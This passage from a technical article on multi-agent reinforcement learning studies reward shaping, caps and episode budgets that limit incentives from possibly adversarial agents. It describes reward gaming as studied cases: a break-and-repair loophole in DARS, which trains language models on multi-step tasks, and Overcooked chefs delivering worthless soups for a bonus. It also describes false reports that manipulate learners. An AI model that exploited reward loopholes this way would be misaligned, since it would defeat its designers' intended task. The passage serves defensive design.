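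*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how this can happen in DARS, a system that trains language models on multi-step tasks such as household chores in a text game and online shopping. DARS represents a task as a set of conditions, some of which are prerequisites for others. A second language model reads each finished attempt and marks the steps that established, broke or repaired a condition. The potential is a weighted share of the conditions that hold. A condition normally has a weight of 1, but if any of its prerequisites is broken, its weight falls to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of links to the nearest broken prerequisite. Each step earns the change in potential, clipped to between -0.3 and 0.3.

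Take three conditions in a chain, all of which hold. The agent breaks the first, repairs it and then establishes it again:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.168 | -0.832 | -0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Establish it again | 1.000 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent ends where it started, with an extra 0.3. Chen and colleagues give this total, and the intermediate figures follow from their formulas. The agent could in principle repeat the cycle until the episode ends.

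Although the loophole was real, the models did not learn to use it. Chen and colleagues examined 57,600 attempts from three training runs on household chores. Break-and-repair cycles occurred in 1.2–1.5% of all attempts and 2.9–3.3% of failed ones, with no upward trend over training. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added. In stored data from chores, shopping and mathematics, the clip changed the reward on only 0.4–5.2% of steps.

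A more lopsided limit might have changed the result. In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the gains and discarded the losses. The number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Any limit with a floor of zero also discards the losses. The incentive networks in LIO output values between 0 and 2, so they could not send a complete potential-based reward.

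On the shopping tasks, the cap lowered the success rate even though there was no exploit to prevent. A small model trained with the clip at 0.3 succeeded on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 67.7% with the clip at 1, where it never takes effect because the potential lies between 0 and 1. The same model reached 65.9% without any shaping, so capped shaping did worse than none. Chen and colleagues point out that opening or abandoning a product changes several conditions at once, and the lower clip cut off those large changes. The comparison is limited because they chose between settings on the same tasks they report, but a second training run with the clip at 0.3 gave almost the same result, 63.2%.

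If the steps of a potential-based reward are too large, scaling down the potential is safer than clipping them. When $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $B$, no step's reward can exceed $B$ in magnitude, and the sum still cancels because a scaled potential is still a potential. Chen and colleagues also built a version that carries whatever the clip removes over to later steps, though they did not use it in any reported run. In the example above, the break would give -0.3 immediately and carry over -0.532. The repair would then give -0.033 instead of 0.3, so the agent would gain nothing from the cycle. However, an episode can end before the full carried amount has been applied.

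Other parts of a training program can also disturb the cancellation. In DARS, the potential differences cancel only without discounting, but the learner discounts later rewards. It also normalises rewards within groups of attempts. Because of the discounting, the normalisation and the clipping, Chen and colleagues claim no guarantee for the system as trained. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys the conditions under which such guarantees hold despite reward normalisation, critics and replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse. A designer who exempts a reward from the cap because of its form should check that the reward still has that form when it reaches the update.

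### Rewards that depend on what the agent has learned

Some useful rewards depend on the agent's past as well as its current state. A bonus for trying something new, for instance, should disappear once it is no longer new. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended potentials to cover such cases. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. If $h_t$ is that history up to step $t$, the added reward is

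$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Over a single episode, these rewards cancel except for the final potential, which may depend on what the agent did. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the effect of this final potential fades if $\phi$ is bounded and never falls during training. Because such a potential can rise only so far, for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a point in training after which it can no longer rise by $\varepsilon$. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the task.

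If $\phi$ can rise by at most $B$ over the whole of training, it can rise by $\varepsilon$ or more in at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes, which gives a rough bound on the harm. These episodes could come at any time, so a potential that stays flat for a long time could still distort learning late in training. The theorem also covers only one learner in a fixed environment, and other agents that are still learning would change that learner's task.

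One of their experiments uses 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. One agent was shaped using the number of different levers it had tried so far as the potential. It explored more widely than an unshaped agent and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. A second agent received a bonus for varying its recent choices, and it alternated between the rewarding lever and the others because doing so kept earning the bonus.

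In another experiment, Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley and receives a reward of −1 at each step. They compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom. When they added distance as a plain reward at each step, the agent learned to avoid the exit, because leaving would have ended the added rewards. Using distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning. When they instead used a slightly smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training, the agent learned to escape sooner.

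The width of the valley limited the plain reward at every step, as a cap would, but the reward still failed because the agent could keep collecting it. A reward of this kind therefore needs a limit on the total, even when each step is limited.

### Bonuses for events

Designers more often give a fixed bonus whenever something useful happens. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus an agent can earn only once does not accumulate, but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. A repeatable bonus can also encourage the agent to delay, as a constant incentive does.

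Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, show how badly a modest bonus can misdirect a team. They used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two chefs prepare soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs, and one has to pass ingredients and dishes across it. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20, but the simulator lets the chefs start cooking with fewer. Its built-in shaping gives a bonus of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is needed, and 5 for collecting a cooked soup, even if nobody ordered it. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action.

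Urgun and Gungor capped each chef's total shaping reward at every step to between -8 and 8, but a bonus of 5 falls within that range. After training, the chefs delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All of them were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

A tighter cap would have made the mistake smaller without correcting it. With a cap of 2, collecting a worthless soup would still have earned 2 more reward than standing still, and any cap above zero would still have rewarded collecting it. A cap of zero would have removed the useful bonuses along with the harmful one, and agents that learned from the task reward alone scored 0 in this layout.

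The chefs settled on one-onion soups even though, by the values above, a valid soup earns the pair 37 in total, including the delivery, and a one-onion soup earns only 11. They could have learned to make valid soups, since pairs that Urgun and Gungor later trained on a repaired reward made more than four per episode. The most likely explanation is that a one-onion soup is much easier to find by chance, and the bonus then reinforced making it. An event bonus can trap learners in this way even when the intended behaviour earns more reward.

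To repair the reward, Urgun and Gungor gave a language model a diagnostic that replays a recorded situation twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards. Under the built-in shaping, the difference was +5 for collecting a worthless soup and 0 for starting an incomplete recipe. The model first penalised both actions. Invalid soups disappeared, but so did all deliveries, and the task return was 0. Deliveries began only when the model also rewarded both chefs for useful ingredients in the pot, which raised the return to 110.7 in a trial run. The final version, which also rewarded the supplier whenever its partner collected a valid soup, averaged 87.2 across five new runs.

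Who received the bonus mattered as much as what it was for. Urgun and Gungor compared the built-in shaping with a version that had the same terms and amounts but split each bonus equally between the chefs:

| Reward | Equal or partly shared credit | All credit to the acting chef |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Repaired reward | 68.1 | 0.4 |

The repaired reward changed only how credit for placing ingredients was divided. Previously, when the cook placed an ingredient, the cook received 4.5 and the supplier received 1.5. Now the cook received all 6. The team's total shaping reward stayed the same, which the researchers confirmed by replaying all 120,000 steps of the final evaluation. But useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Only the supplier could provide ingredients, and it no longer received a share of the reward when the cook placed them.

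These results come from two agents and five training seeds per condition, although the return fell in every seed. They apply to learners that keep individual rewards, as LIO's recipients do. How the reward is split between agents would make no difference to a team that trains on one pooled reward. For individual learners, a cap low enough to remove the supplier's share could itself cause the problem, because it would have much the same effect as rewarding only the cook.

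### Incentives from other agents

A potential-based incentive from another agent cannot change which behavior is best for the recipient. In ER(2,1), a potential-based reward for pulling the lever would cancel out by the end of the episode, and the recipient would again do better by standing still.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the same point with the Prisoner's Dilemma by replacing each player's reward with the sum of both players' rewards. Under the payoffs used earlier, each player then gets -2 if both cooperate, -3 if one defects and -4 if both do. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other player does. The added reward has changed the game and its equilibrium, which is what a well-meaning sender wants, but a hostile sender can change the game just as easily.

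Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary rewards into a form that cannot change the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that a 2015 method appeared to do this with potentials that depend on actions and time, but later work showed that the best policy could still change. An action-dependent potential shifts the value of each action by a different amount. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must therefore add the potential back before it compares actions. LIO's policy-gradient recipients have no such step. Another method reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training. This protects the original task, but in the Escape Room it would also remove the lever agent's reason to pull.

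The recipient should therefore cap every incentive from another agent. This includes any incentive the sender describes as potential-based, unless the recipient can calculate the potential itself. Without the potential, the recipient cannot tell whether the sender will later subtract the reward it added.

| Added reward | Can it change which behaviour is best? | Limit to use | What the limit leaves to check |
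|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based term that the recipient or a trusted designer calculates | No, if the potential depends only on the state, uses the learner's discount factor and is zero wherever an episode ends | Leave the reward uncapped and scale down the potential if its steps are too large | Which equilibrium the agents reach, and whether normalisation or clipping elsewhere breaks the cancellation |
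| Event bonus | Yes | Cap each step and the episode total, or pay once only | Whether the event helps the task, and whether every agent that contributes gets a share |
| Incentive from another agent | Yes, and it has to if it is to work | Always cap it, before adding it to the task reward | Whether the payment depends on what the recipient does, and whether it rewards the right action |

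## Setting the cap and the episode budget

A recipient that caps the incentives it counts must set the cap high enough for honest senders to make cooperation worthwhile, but low enough that one faulty sender cannot outweigh the task reward. Both limits can be calculated in small games. The calculation also shows that a per-step cap can fail on its own, because a sender that gives incentives at every step gains more influence the longer an episode lasts. The recipient may therefore also need an episode budget, which limits how much it counts from one sender over a whole episode.

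### How much an incentive has to cover

An incentive works only if it exceeds what the recipient loses by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let R be the payoff when both players cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. A player that cooperates loses T − R if its partner cooperates and P − S if its partner defects. If defecting earns no incentive, the incentive for cooperating has to exceed the larger of these two losses. In the version used so far, T = 0, R = -1, P = -2 and S = -3, so both losses are 1. In the Escape Room, an agent loses 1 by pulling the lever and nothing by standing still, so the incentive again has to exceed 1.

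Yang and colleagues capped the incentive a LIO sender could give at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Escape Room and 2 in Cleanup. They chose these limits so that an incentive could outweigh any penalty or missed reward from cooperating.

A wider margin above the minimum cap speeds up learning. If an honest sender gives the full cap for cooperating and nothing for defecting, the expression $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$ from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma update is 0.1 with a cap of 1.1, 1 with a cap of 2 and 2 with a cap of 3. But a wider margin also lets a faulty sender add more noise. In the earlier example with two actions worth 1 and 0, an unconditional incentive at those three caps multiplies the number of samples the recipient needs by about 10, 25 and 49.

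Missed rewards are easy to overlook when setting a limit on incentives. When Altmann and colleagues ran LIO for comparison with DRIVE, they set its limit to the largest penalty in each game. In Harvest, where agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby, the limit was 0.25. But agents that cooperate in Harvest lose reward mainly by leaving apples unpicked. In a two-agent test, agents that both cooperated averaged about 0.3 each, while an agent that exploited a cooperator averaged about 0.9. An agent therefore gave up about 0.6 by cooperating with a cooperator, more than twice what one LIO sender could give it.

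### Tokens of a fixed size

Some methods keep the size of the incentive reward fixed throughout. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies one called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends a token worth a reward of $x$ to each neighbour. The neighbour adds this to its own reward, then returns a token worth $x$ if it is now better off than expected or $-x$ if it is worse off.

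In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each collect two tokens and end up with R + 2x. If one player defects, the cooperator receives a token and gets S + x, but returns a negative one, so the defector gets T − x. Two defectors still get P. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x and S + x ≥ P, which Altmann and colleagues combine into

$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}$$

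With the payoffs above, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is one third, so the token must be worth at least 1, the value that MATE originally used. At exactly 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. A player facing a defector gets −2 either way, so the token must be worth slightly more than 1 for the player to strictly prefer cooperating.

A recipient's cap has to allow all the incentives exchanged in a step, both positive and negative. Two cooperators each receive 2x from the other in one step, so a cap of x would remove half of that. A limit that discards negative incentives would remove the penalty for exploiting a partner. Either limit alone raises the second term of the threshold from (T − R)/3 to (T − R)/2, and both together raise it to T − R.

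*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a token can exceed the minimum. It used the Coin Game, in which an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. For two agents that pick up a coin at every step, the formula gives a minimum token of 0.5. The paper tested tokens from 0.25 to 8 with two, four and six agents. Cooperation was high with a token of 1, and with more agents a token of 1.5 appeared to work best. Cooperation failed when tokens were much smaller or much larger, and the range that worked narrowed as the number of agents grew.

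Large tokens fail even though any value above the minimum satisfies the formula, probably because of how the neighbour decides on its reply. For example, an agent might lose 2 when another takes its coin, then receive a token worth 4 from that agent. It is now 2 better off overall and may return a positive token, which rewards the other agent for taking the coin. Even when every agent is honest, token size can thus have an upper limit well below the size at which an adversary would become dangerous.

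Two agents also cooperated less when one used tokens worth 1 and the other used tokens worth 2 than when both used 1 or both used 2. A cap that shrinks one sender's tokens but not another's could have the same effect, so a team that uses MATE should set its cap above the agreed token value.

### Why a cap on each step can fail

ER(3,1) is the smallest Escape Room game that can include a lever-puller, an honest sender and an adversary. One pull of the lever opens the door. Suppose the honest sender waits at the door and gives a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, while the adversary rewards both other agents at every step, whatever they do. The episode lasts at most five steps, and there is no discounting. The totals below are illustrative and are calculated from the rules of the game, not taken from an experiment.

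If the adversary pays 50 and the puller acts at once, the puller loses 1, receives 2 from the honest agent and 50 from the adversary, and ends with 51. If it stands still for five steps, it collects 250. The table also gives the totals for the agent at the door, and for both agents once limits are in place:

| Limit on each sender | Puller: acts at once | Puller: waits five steps | Door agent: leaves at once | Door agent: waits five steps |
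|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 250 | 60 | 250 |
| Cap of 2 per step | 3 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Cap of 2 per step, budget of 2 per episode | 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

With the cap alone, the door agent does better by leaving, but the puller does better by standing still, so the door never opens. The cap reduces the attack to a twenty-fifth of its size, but the agents still fail the task.

Changing the cap would not help. Let $c$ be the cap, $k$ the cost of pulling and $p$ the honest payment, which cannot exceed $c$. Acting at once earns the puller $p - k + c$, which is at most $2c - k$ and so less than $2c$. Waiting for $H$ steps earns $Hc$, so waiting is better in any episode that can last two steps or more. Several honest senders could together outbid the adversary, but with a cap of 2 it would take five, giving the puller 11 for acting and 10 for waiting.

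Adding an episode budget $B$, no smaller than the cap, limits what the puller can collect by waiting. Acting at once is then better if

$$B < c + (p - k)$$

The term in brackets is the puller's profit on the honest payment. With a cap of 2, a payment of 2 and a cost of 1, the budget must be at least 2 and less than 3. The simplest choice is a budget equal to the cap. The recipient then counts the adversary's whole allowance in the first step, so waiting adds nothing to that amount.

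The puller could also wait for four steps and pull the lever on the fifth. With only the cap, it earns 8 over the first four steps and 3 on the fifth, a total of 11, so even a puller that eventually pulls the lever has a reason to delay. With the budget, the total is 3, the same as for pulling at once, and any discounting makes pulling at once slightly better.

The limits conflict when the amount of rewarded work varies between episodes. Suppose some doors need three pulls on successive steps and others need one. The honest agent needs a budget of 6 to reward three pulls. At a three-pull door, the puller gets 9 by working and 6 by waiting. At a one-pull door, it gets 3 by working and still gets 6 by waiting, so the budget needed for three-pull doors encourages it to stall at one-pull doors.

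A designer who knows which actions count as work could avoid this by releasing another 2 of each sender's budget after every pull. Subtracting each sender's average incentive, as described earlier, would remove a constant incentive. Both remedies are untested here, and neither they nor the budget would stop an adversary that rewards only standing still. Under the cap and budget of 2, the puller would then get 1 for pulling and 2 for standing still.

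### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

All these limits are in units of task reward, so they become wrong if the scale of the task reward changes. Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 10 raises the loss for cooperating from 1 to 10. A cap of 2 would then block every incentive large enough to work. Dividing the original payoffs by 10 reduces the loss to 0.1, and the same cap then allows incentives of up to 20 times the loss. Adding a constant to every payoff changes neither the loss nor the required cap.

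Normalising the recipient's returns, a common way to stabilise training, does not fix an incentive that is too small. Altmann and colleagues point out that it leaves the ratio between incentives and task rewards unchanged. If cooperating lowers the recipient's task reward by 10 and the incentive is 2, dividing both by the same number still leaves the incentive at a fifth of the lost reward.

Altmann and colleagues tested the effect of such changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. Each run lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each, with 20 runs per method. In one schedule, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they decayed to about 2% of their original size. In a third, they began at ten times the original size and rose in steps, and in a fourth they oscillated while shrinking towards zero.

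MATE's token stayed at 1 throughout. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Harvest under steady growth, and in some of the other cases it did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO learns the size of its payments up to a limit, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under steady growth, the loss from cooperating passes 3 at epoch 2,000, halfway through training. After that, no payment LIO could make would cover the loss in a single round. On the schedule that starts at ten times the original rewards, its payments were too small from the beginning.

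### DRIVE's alternative

DRIVE has no fixed payment to go out of date. An agent whose latest reward was at least as good as expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current epoch and the reported one. If $r^i$ is an agent's reward and $\bar r^{\,i}$ its average, the agent then learns from

$$r^i + \min_j\,(\bar r^{\,j} - r^i) - \min_j\,(\bar r^{\,i} - r^j)$$

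The first minimum covers the replies to its own report, and the second covers the reports it received from others. Either term is zero if no report was sent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector gets 0 and reports it. The cooperator's average is -3, so it replies with -3. The defector's reward falls to -3 and the cooperator's rises to 0, which swaps their payoffs. Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does. It earns -1 instead of -3 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of -2 if the partner defects. The full swap takes time, though. If both players cooperated until the defection began, the cooperator's average is still close to -1 at first, so the defector ends up with about -1, the same as it would have got by cooperating.

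DRIVE's replies are differences between task rewards, so they grow and shrink with those rewards. Cooperation under DRIVE barely changed on the first three schedules. On the oscillating schedule, it dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

Altmann and colleagues also prove that DRIVE keeps cooperation the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive factor and shifted by the same constant within each epoch. Another theorem extends the invariance to larger games if agents normalise their returns. Neither theorem guarantees that agents will learn to cooperate, and neither covers clipping, saturation or reward changes that depend on the state of the game.

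That exclusion matters if a recipient wants to cap DRIVE's exchanges. Suppose the agents limit every difference to between $-c$ and $c$. A defector facing a cooperator then gets $T - c$ instead of $S$, and the cooperator gets $S + c$ instead of $T$. Cooperating remains the better choice only if $c$ exceeds both $T - R$ and $P - S$. For the usual payoffs, a cap of 2 is enough. If those payoffs are multiplied by ten and the cap stays at 2, the defector gets -2 while mutual cooperation gives -10, so defecting against a cooperator is again the better choice. A fixed cap therefore makes DRIVE sensitive to reward scale, which it was designed to avoid.

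### False reports

Leaving DRIVE uncapped is risky because of false replies. A false reply of -50 lowers its target's reward by 50, and truthful replies from other neighbours cannot offset it, because the target learns from the lowest reply it receives.

An invented reward in the opening report is at least as serious. Suppose an adversary reports a reward of 50 at every step to an agent whose average is -1. The agent computes a difference of -51 and subtracts it, which adds 51 to its own reward. This is almost exactly the constant payment from the *PIMbot* experiments, even though this protocol has no payments to set. The agent's reply would penalise the adversary by 51, but the adversary can ignore it. Altmann and colleagues analyse only false reports from agents that should have stayed silent, and they expect little harm from those.

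A defector can also escape the penalty by never reporting its reward, because it then receives no replies. If it does report, one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise it. Altmann and colleagues conclude that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that both defects and refuses to take part.

*MEDIATE* adapts the payment in another way. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and changes it after every epoch according to how much its critic's estimate of future reward has moved. The agents then average their tokens, because unequal ones reduce cooperation. In a two-agent Coin Game with scaled-down rewards, agents using the better of two versions took coins of their own colour 97% of the time, compared with 69% for MATE's fixed token of 1 and 50% for choosing coins at random. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, by Mizuno,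 Namikoshi and Sakurai, also replaces MATE's hand-tuned token with one that adapts.

Averaging gives one agent a lot of influence. If three agents propose a token of 1 and a fourth proposes 50, the average is 13.25. The others cannot tell who proposed 50, because the protocol keeps each proposal private by splitting it into shares. Altmann and colleagues recommend further tests with adversaries.

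In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents observe what happens to their peers and use their own rewards to infer how well those peers are doing, so they don't need reports, which could be falsified. But an agent may infer wrongly if its peers value the same outcome differently, a case the paper tests.

A recipient could apply the same principle to its cap. It would track task rewards separately from incentives, use the task rewards to estimate how much it loses by cooperating, and set the cap at, for example, twice that loss. This gives a cap of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would rise to 20 if the payoffs increased tenfold. The calculation doesn't rely on reports from other agents. However, the recipient must keep trying both actions to estimate the difference in their rewards, and an adversary could still distort that estimate by changing how it plays. Updating the cap slowly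 and keeping it below a fixed maximum would limit the adversary's influence. This method is inferred from the scaling results and still needs to be tested experimentally.

### Budgets and costs for the sender

Most published limits apply to the agent giving the reward. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compared three rules in a version of Harvest with ten agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents could choose to give a reward of 1, shared equally among everyone in range. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost the same amount. Under the fixed budget, the giver lost nothing, but each agent could give a total of only 40 per episode. Under the replenishable budget, an agent started with nothing to give and could give 1 for every two apples it had picked.

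Only the zero-sum agents avoided a long collapse in which everyone picked too many apples. They settled at their best performance by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. Agents with either kind of budget performed much like agents that could not give rewards at all.

This is weak evidence about budgets as a safeguard, because the advantage of the zero-sum rule was partly accidental. Agents in Harvest can remove one another from the game for 25 steps with a tagging beam. Lupu and Precup suggest that random exploration sometimes forced agents to give rewards, and that zero-sum agents learned to tag anyone in range to avoid losing reward this way. They were then already good at tagging when the group needed it to protect the apples. Agents with a budget got no such feedback. By the end of training, agents under all three rules had almost stopped giving rewards. Lupu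 and Precup warned that frequent gifts from a large enough budget could draw agents away from the task, but they did not test at what point this happens.

Fixed budgets did little to increase cooperation in the *MEDIATE* comparison either. Agents with a gifting budget took their own coins 54% of the time in the scaled-down game, compared with 50% for agents without incentives. With six agents, both figures were 16%. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still includes both zero-sum gifting and a fixed budget that resets at the start of each episode.

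LIO uses a cost instead of a budget, and the right weight for the cost varies by game. Yang and colleagues set the weight to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In the Escape Room they set it to 1 but trained the cost separately with a small step size. They mention budgets as a possible alternative.

Charging the sender in full creates a different problem. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, changed LIO so that senders pay incentives out of their own rewards, up to a maximum of T − S. For the usual payoffs, that maximum is 3, and the sender changes its payment for cooperation in proportion to

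$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\gamma} - \theta$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate of the players' policies and $\theta$ is the partner's probability of cooperating. The first term is the benefit of making the partner more cooperative. The second is the cost, which rises as the partner cooperates more often and collects more payments. Once the partner always cooperates, the sender keeps up its payments only if the first term is at least 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this requires a learning rate of at least 0.005. If learning is slower, the sender cuts its payments and cooperation does not settle. Sun and colleagues prove this for two players that start with identical policies and incentives.

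*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a study of peer rewards in populations of simple strategies, treats the cost to the sender and the effect on the recipient as separate quantities. The same distinction shows which rules would restrain an adversary:

| Rule | Cost to the sender | Limit on the amount | Does it restrain a sender that ignores its own reward? |
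|---|---|---|---|
| LIO's cost term | A penalty in the sender's learning objective | 2 per step in the Escape Room, applied by the sender | No |
| Zero-sum gifting | Equal to the gift | No limit on the total | No |
| Fixed gifting budget | None | 40 per episode in Harvest | Yes, if the environment enforces it |
| Replenishable gifting budget | None | 1 for every two apples picked | Yes, if the environment enforces it, but a successful adversary can give more |
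| Paid incentives | Equal to the incentive | 3 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Only through the limit, if something outside the sender enforces it |
| Recipient's cap and episode budget | None | Set by the recipient | Yes |

A reward penalty for sending incentives would not have deterred the adversary in the *PIMbot* experiments unless it was trying to keep its own reward high. A recipient can enforce a limit without the sender's cooperation by adding up the incentives it receives. But its budget applies to each sender separately, so three adversaries could together contribute three times as much as one.

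## Applying the cap and checking for saturation

Whether a cap and episode budget preserve or erase the task reward depends on the order of steps in the recipient's program. Most importantly, the program should limit incentives before adding them to the task reward, so that the limits don't apply to the task reward itself. Even then, all payments above the cap count the same, so the recipient should also check that its rewards still distinguish between its actions.

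### The order of operations

The recipient runs the procedure below, where `c` is the cap, `B` is the episode budget and `β` is a small step size. The function `clip(x, low, high)` returns the value between `low` and `high` that is nearest to `x`.

```
at the start of each episode:
    budget[i] ← B for every sender i

at each time step:
    for each known sender i:
        p ← sum of i's authentic, finite payments for this step
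        p ← clip(p, -c, c)
        if budget[i] = 0:
            q[i] ← 0
        else:
            p ← clip(p, -budget[i], budget[i])
            budget[i] ← budget[i] - |p|
            q[i] ← p - mean[i]
            mean[i] ← mean[i] + β (p - mean[i])
    incentive ← combine(q)
    reward ← task reward + incentive
```

This puts together the *PIMbot* recommendations and the calculations above, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

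The program authenticates senders first because every later stage tracks each sender separately. A robot that could sign messages under five names would get five caps and five budgets. The program adds up everything a sender gives in one step before clipping, since otherwise the sender could avoid the cap by splitting a reward of 50 into 25 rewards of 2. It also discards anything that is not a finite number, because many clipping functions pass "not a number" (NaN) values through unchanged, and a single NaN could corrupt every parameter of the policy.

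The program clips each reward before deducting it from the sender's budget, so an honest sender can't use up its budget by mistakenly sending one oversized reward. With a cap of 2 and a budget of 6, a mistaken reward of 50 is clipped to 2, which leaves 4 for the rest of the episode. The program deducts the absolute value of each reward because a sender could otherwise alternate between 2 and -2 without ever running out.

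The program has to apply the cap before it computes and subtracts the running mean. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and a sender starts giving 50 at every step. Ignoring the budget, a program that subtracts the mean first and then clips would count the full 2 for about 320 steps, until the mean reached 48. If it clips first, the remainder starts at 2 and shrinks to 0.08 over the same period. Subtracting first would also double the influence of a sender that gives 50 for standing still and nothing for pulling the lever. If the recipient does each half the time, the mean is 25 and the remainders are 25 and -25. Clipping turns these into 2 and -2, a gap of 4, whereas clipping first would leave a gap of 2.

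Once a sender has spent its budget, the program counts zero and stops subtracting the mean. Otherwise, every remaining step of the episode would carry a small penalty.

Subtracting the mean has a side effect even with honest senders. If a sender gives 2 for pulling the lever and its mean has reached 1, the recipient gets a reward of −1 for every step on which the sender gives nothing. This encourages prompt action in the Escape Room, but it would penalise waiting in a task that requires it. When the budget equals the cap, the recipient can leave out the mean, because waiting already earns nothing extra.

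The task reward is added last so that no limit changes it. Clipping the total can give every action the same reward, as in the earlier example with an incentive of 50. In the Escape Room, a limit on the total must also be at least 10 to preserve the reward of 10 for escaping through the door. A sender could then raise the reward for standing still from 0 to 10, the same as for escaping, whereas a cap of 2 on the incentive would allow only 2.

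Experiments on language models show that the order can matter in practice. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to the same question, adds up the rewards for each answer, and then normalises the totals by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same update as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. When Liu and colleagues normalised each reward before adding, the second pair had twice the effect. Over five runs on a tool-use task, normalising first led to higher scores for both correctness and format.

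A recipient should copy the order but not the rescaling, because dividing each sender's payments by their standard deviation would give a sender whose payments vary between 0 and 0.01 as much influence as one whose payments vary between 0 and 2.

### Combining several senders

The combined influence of *k* colluding senders can reach *k* times the cap. The recipient can reduce it by combining payments differently, but this can also eliminate the influence of honest senders.

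Suppose a recipient has five possible senders and a cap of 2, and pulling the lever costs it 1. Each honest sender that wants the lever pulled gives 2 for it, while an adversary gives 50 for standing still. The recipient could add up the capped payments, average them or take a trimmed mean, which here discards the highest and lowest payments and averages the other three. Without subtracting running means, the recipient's total rewards are:

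| Method | One honest payer, no adversary | One honest payer, one adversary | Four honest payers, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Pull 1, stand 0 | Pull 1, stand 2 | Pull 7, stand 2 |
| Mean | Pull -0.6, stand 0 | Pull -0.6, stand 0.4 | Pull 0.6, stand 0.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Pull -1, stand 0 | Pull -1, stand 0 | Pull 1, stand 0 |

The trimmed mean removes the adversary's influence completely, but it also discards a lone honest reward, so the team fails even when nobody attacks it. Lone rewards are normal in a small Escape Room, where the agent at the door may be the only one with a reason to reward others.

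Discarding the *f* highest and *f* lowest payments keeps the result within the range of the honest payments, provided there are at most *f* adversaries and more than 2*f* senders. However, an action rewarded by *f* senders or fewer then counts as unrewarded, so trimming suits large teams in which many members benefit from the same action. The protection also fails if *f* is smaller than the number of adversaries. For example, when two adversaries face three honest payers and the recipient discards one payment from each end, standing still earns 0.67 and pulling earns 0.33, although a plain sum would have favoured pulling by 5 to 4. Discarding two from each end leaves only the middle payment, which is 1 for pulling and 0 for standing still.

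A single cap on the combined incentive would be worse than separate caps, because one sender could use up the whole amount. With a shared cap of 2, an unconditional incentive of 50 reaches the cap by itself, so an honest incentive of 2 adds nothing. The agent then earns 1 by pulling and 2 by standing still.

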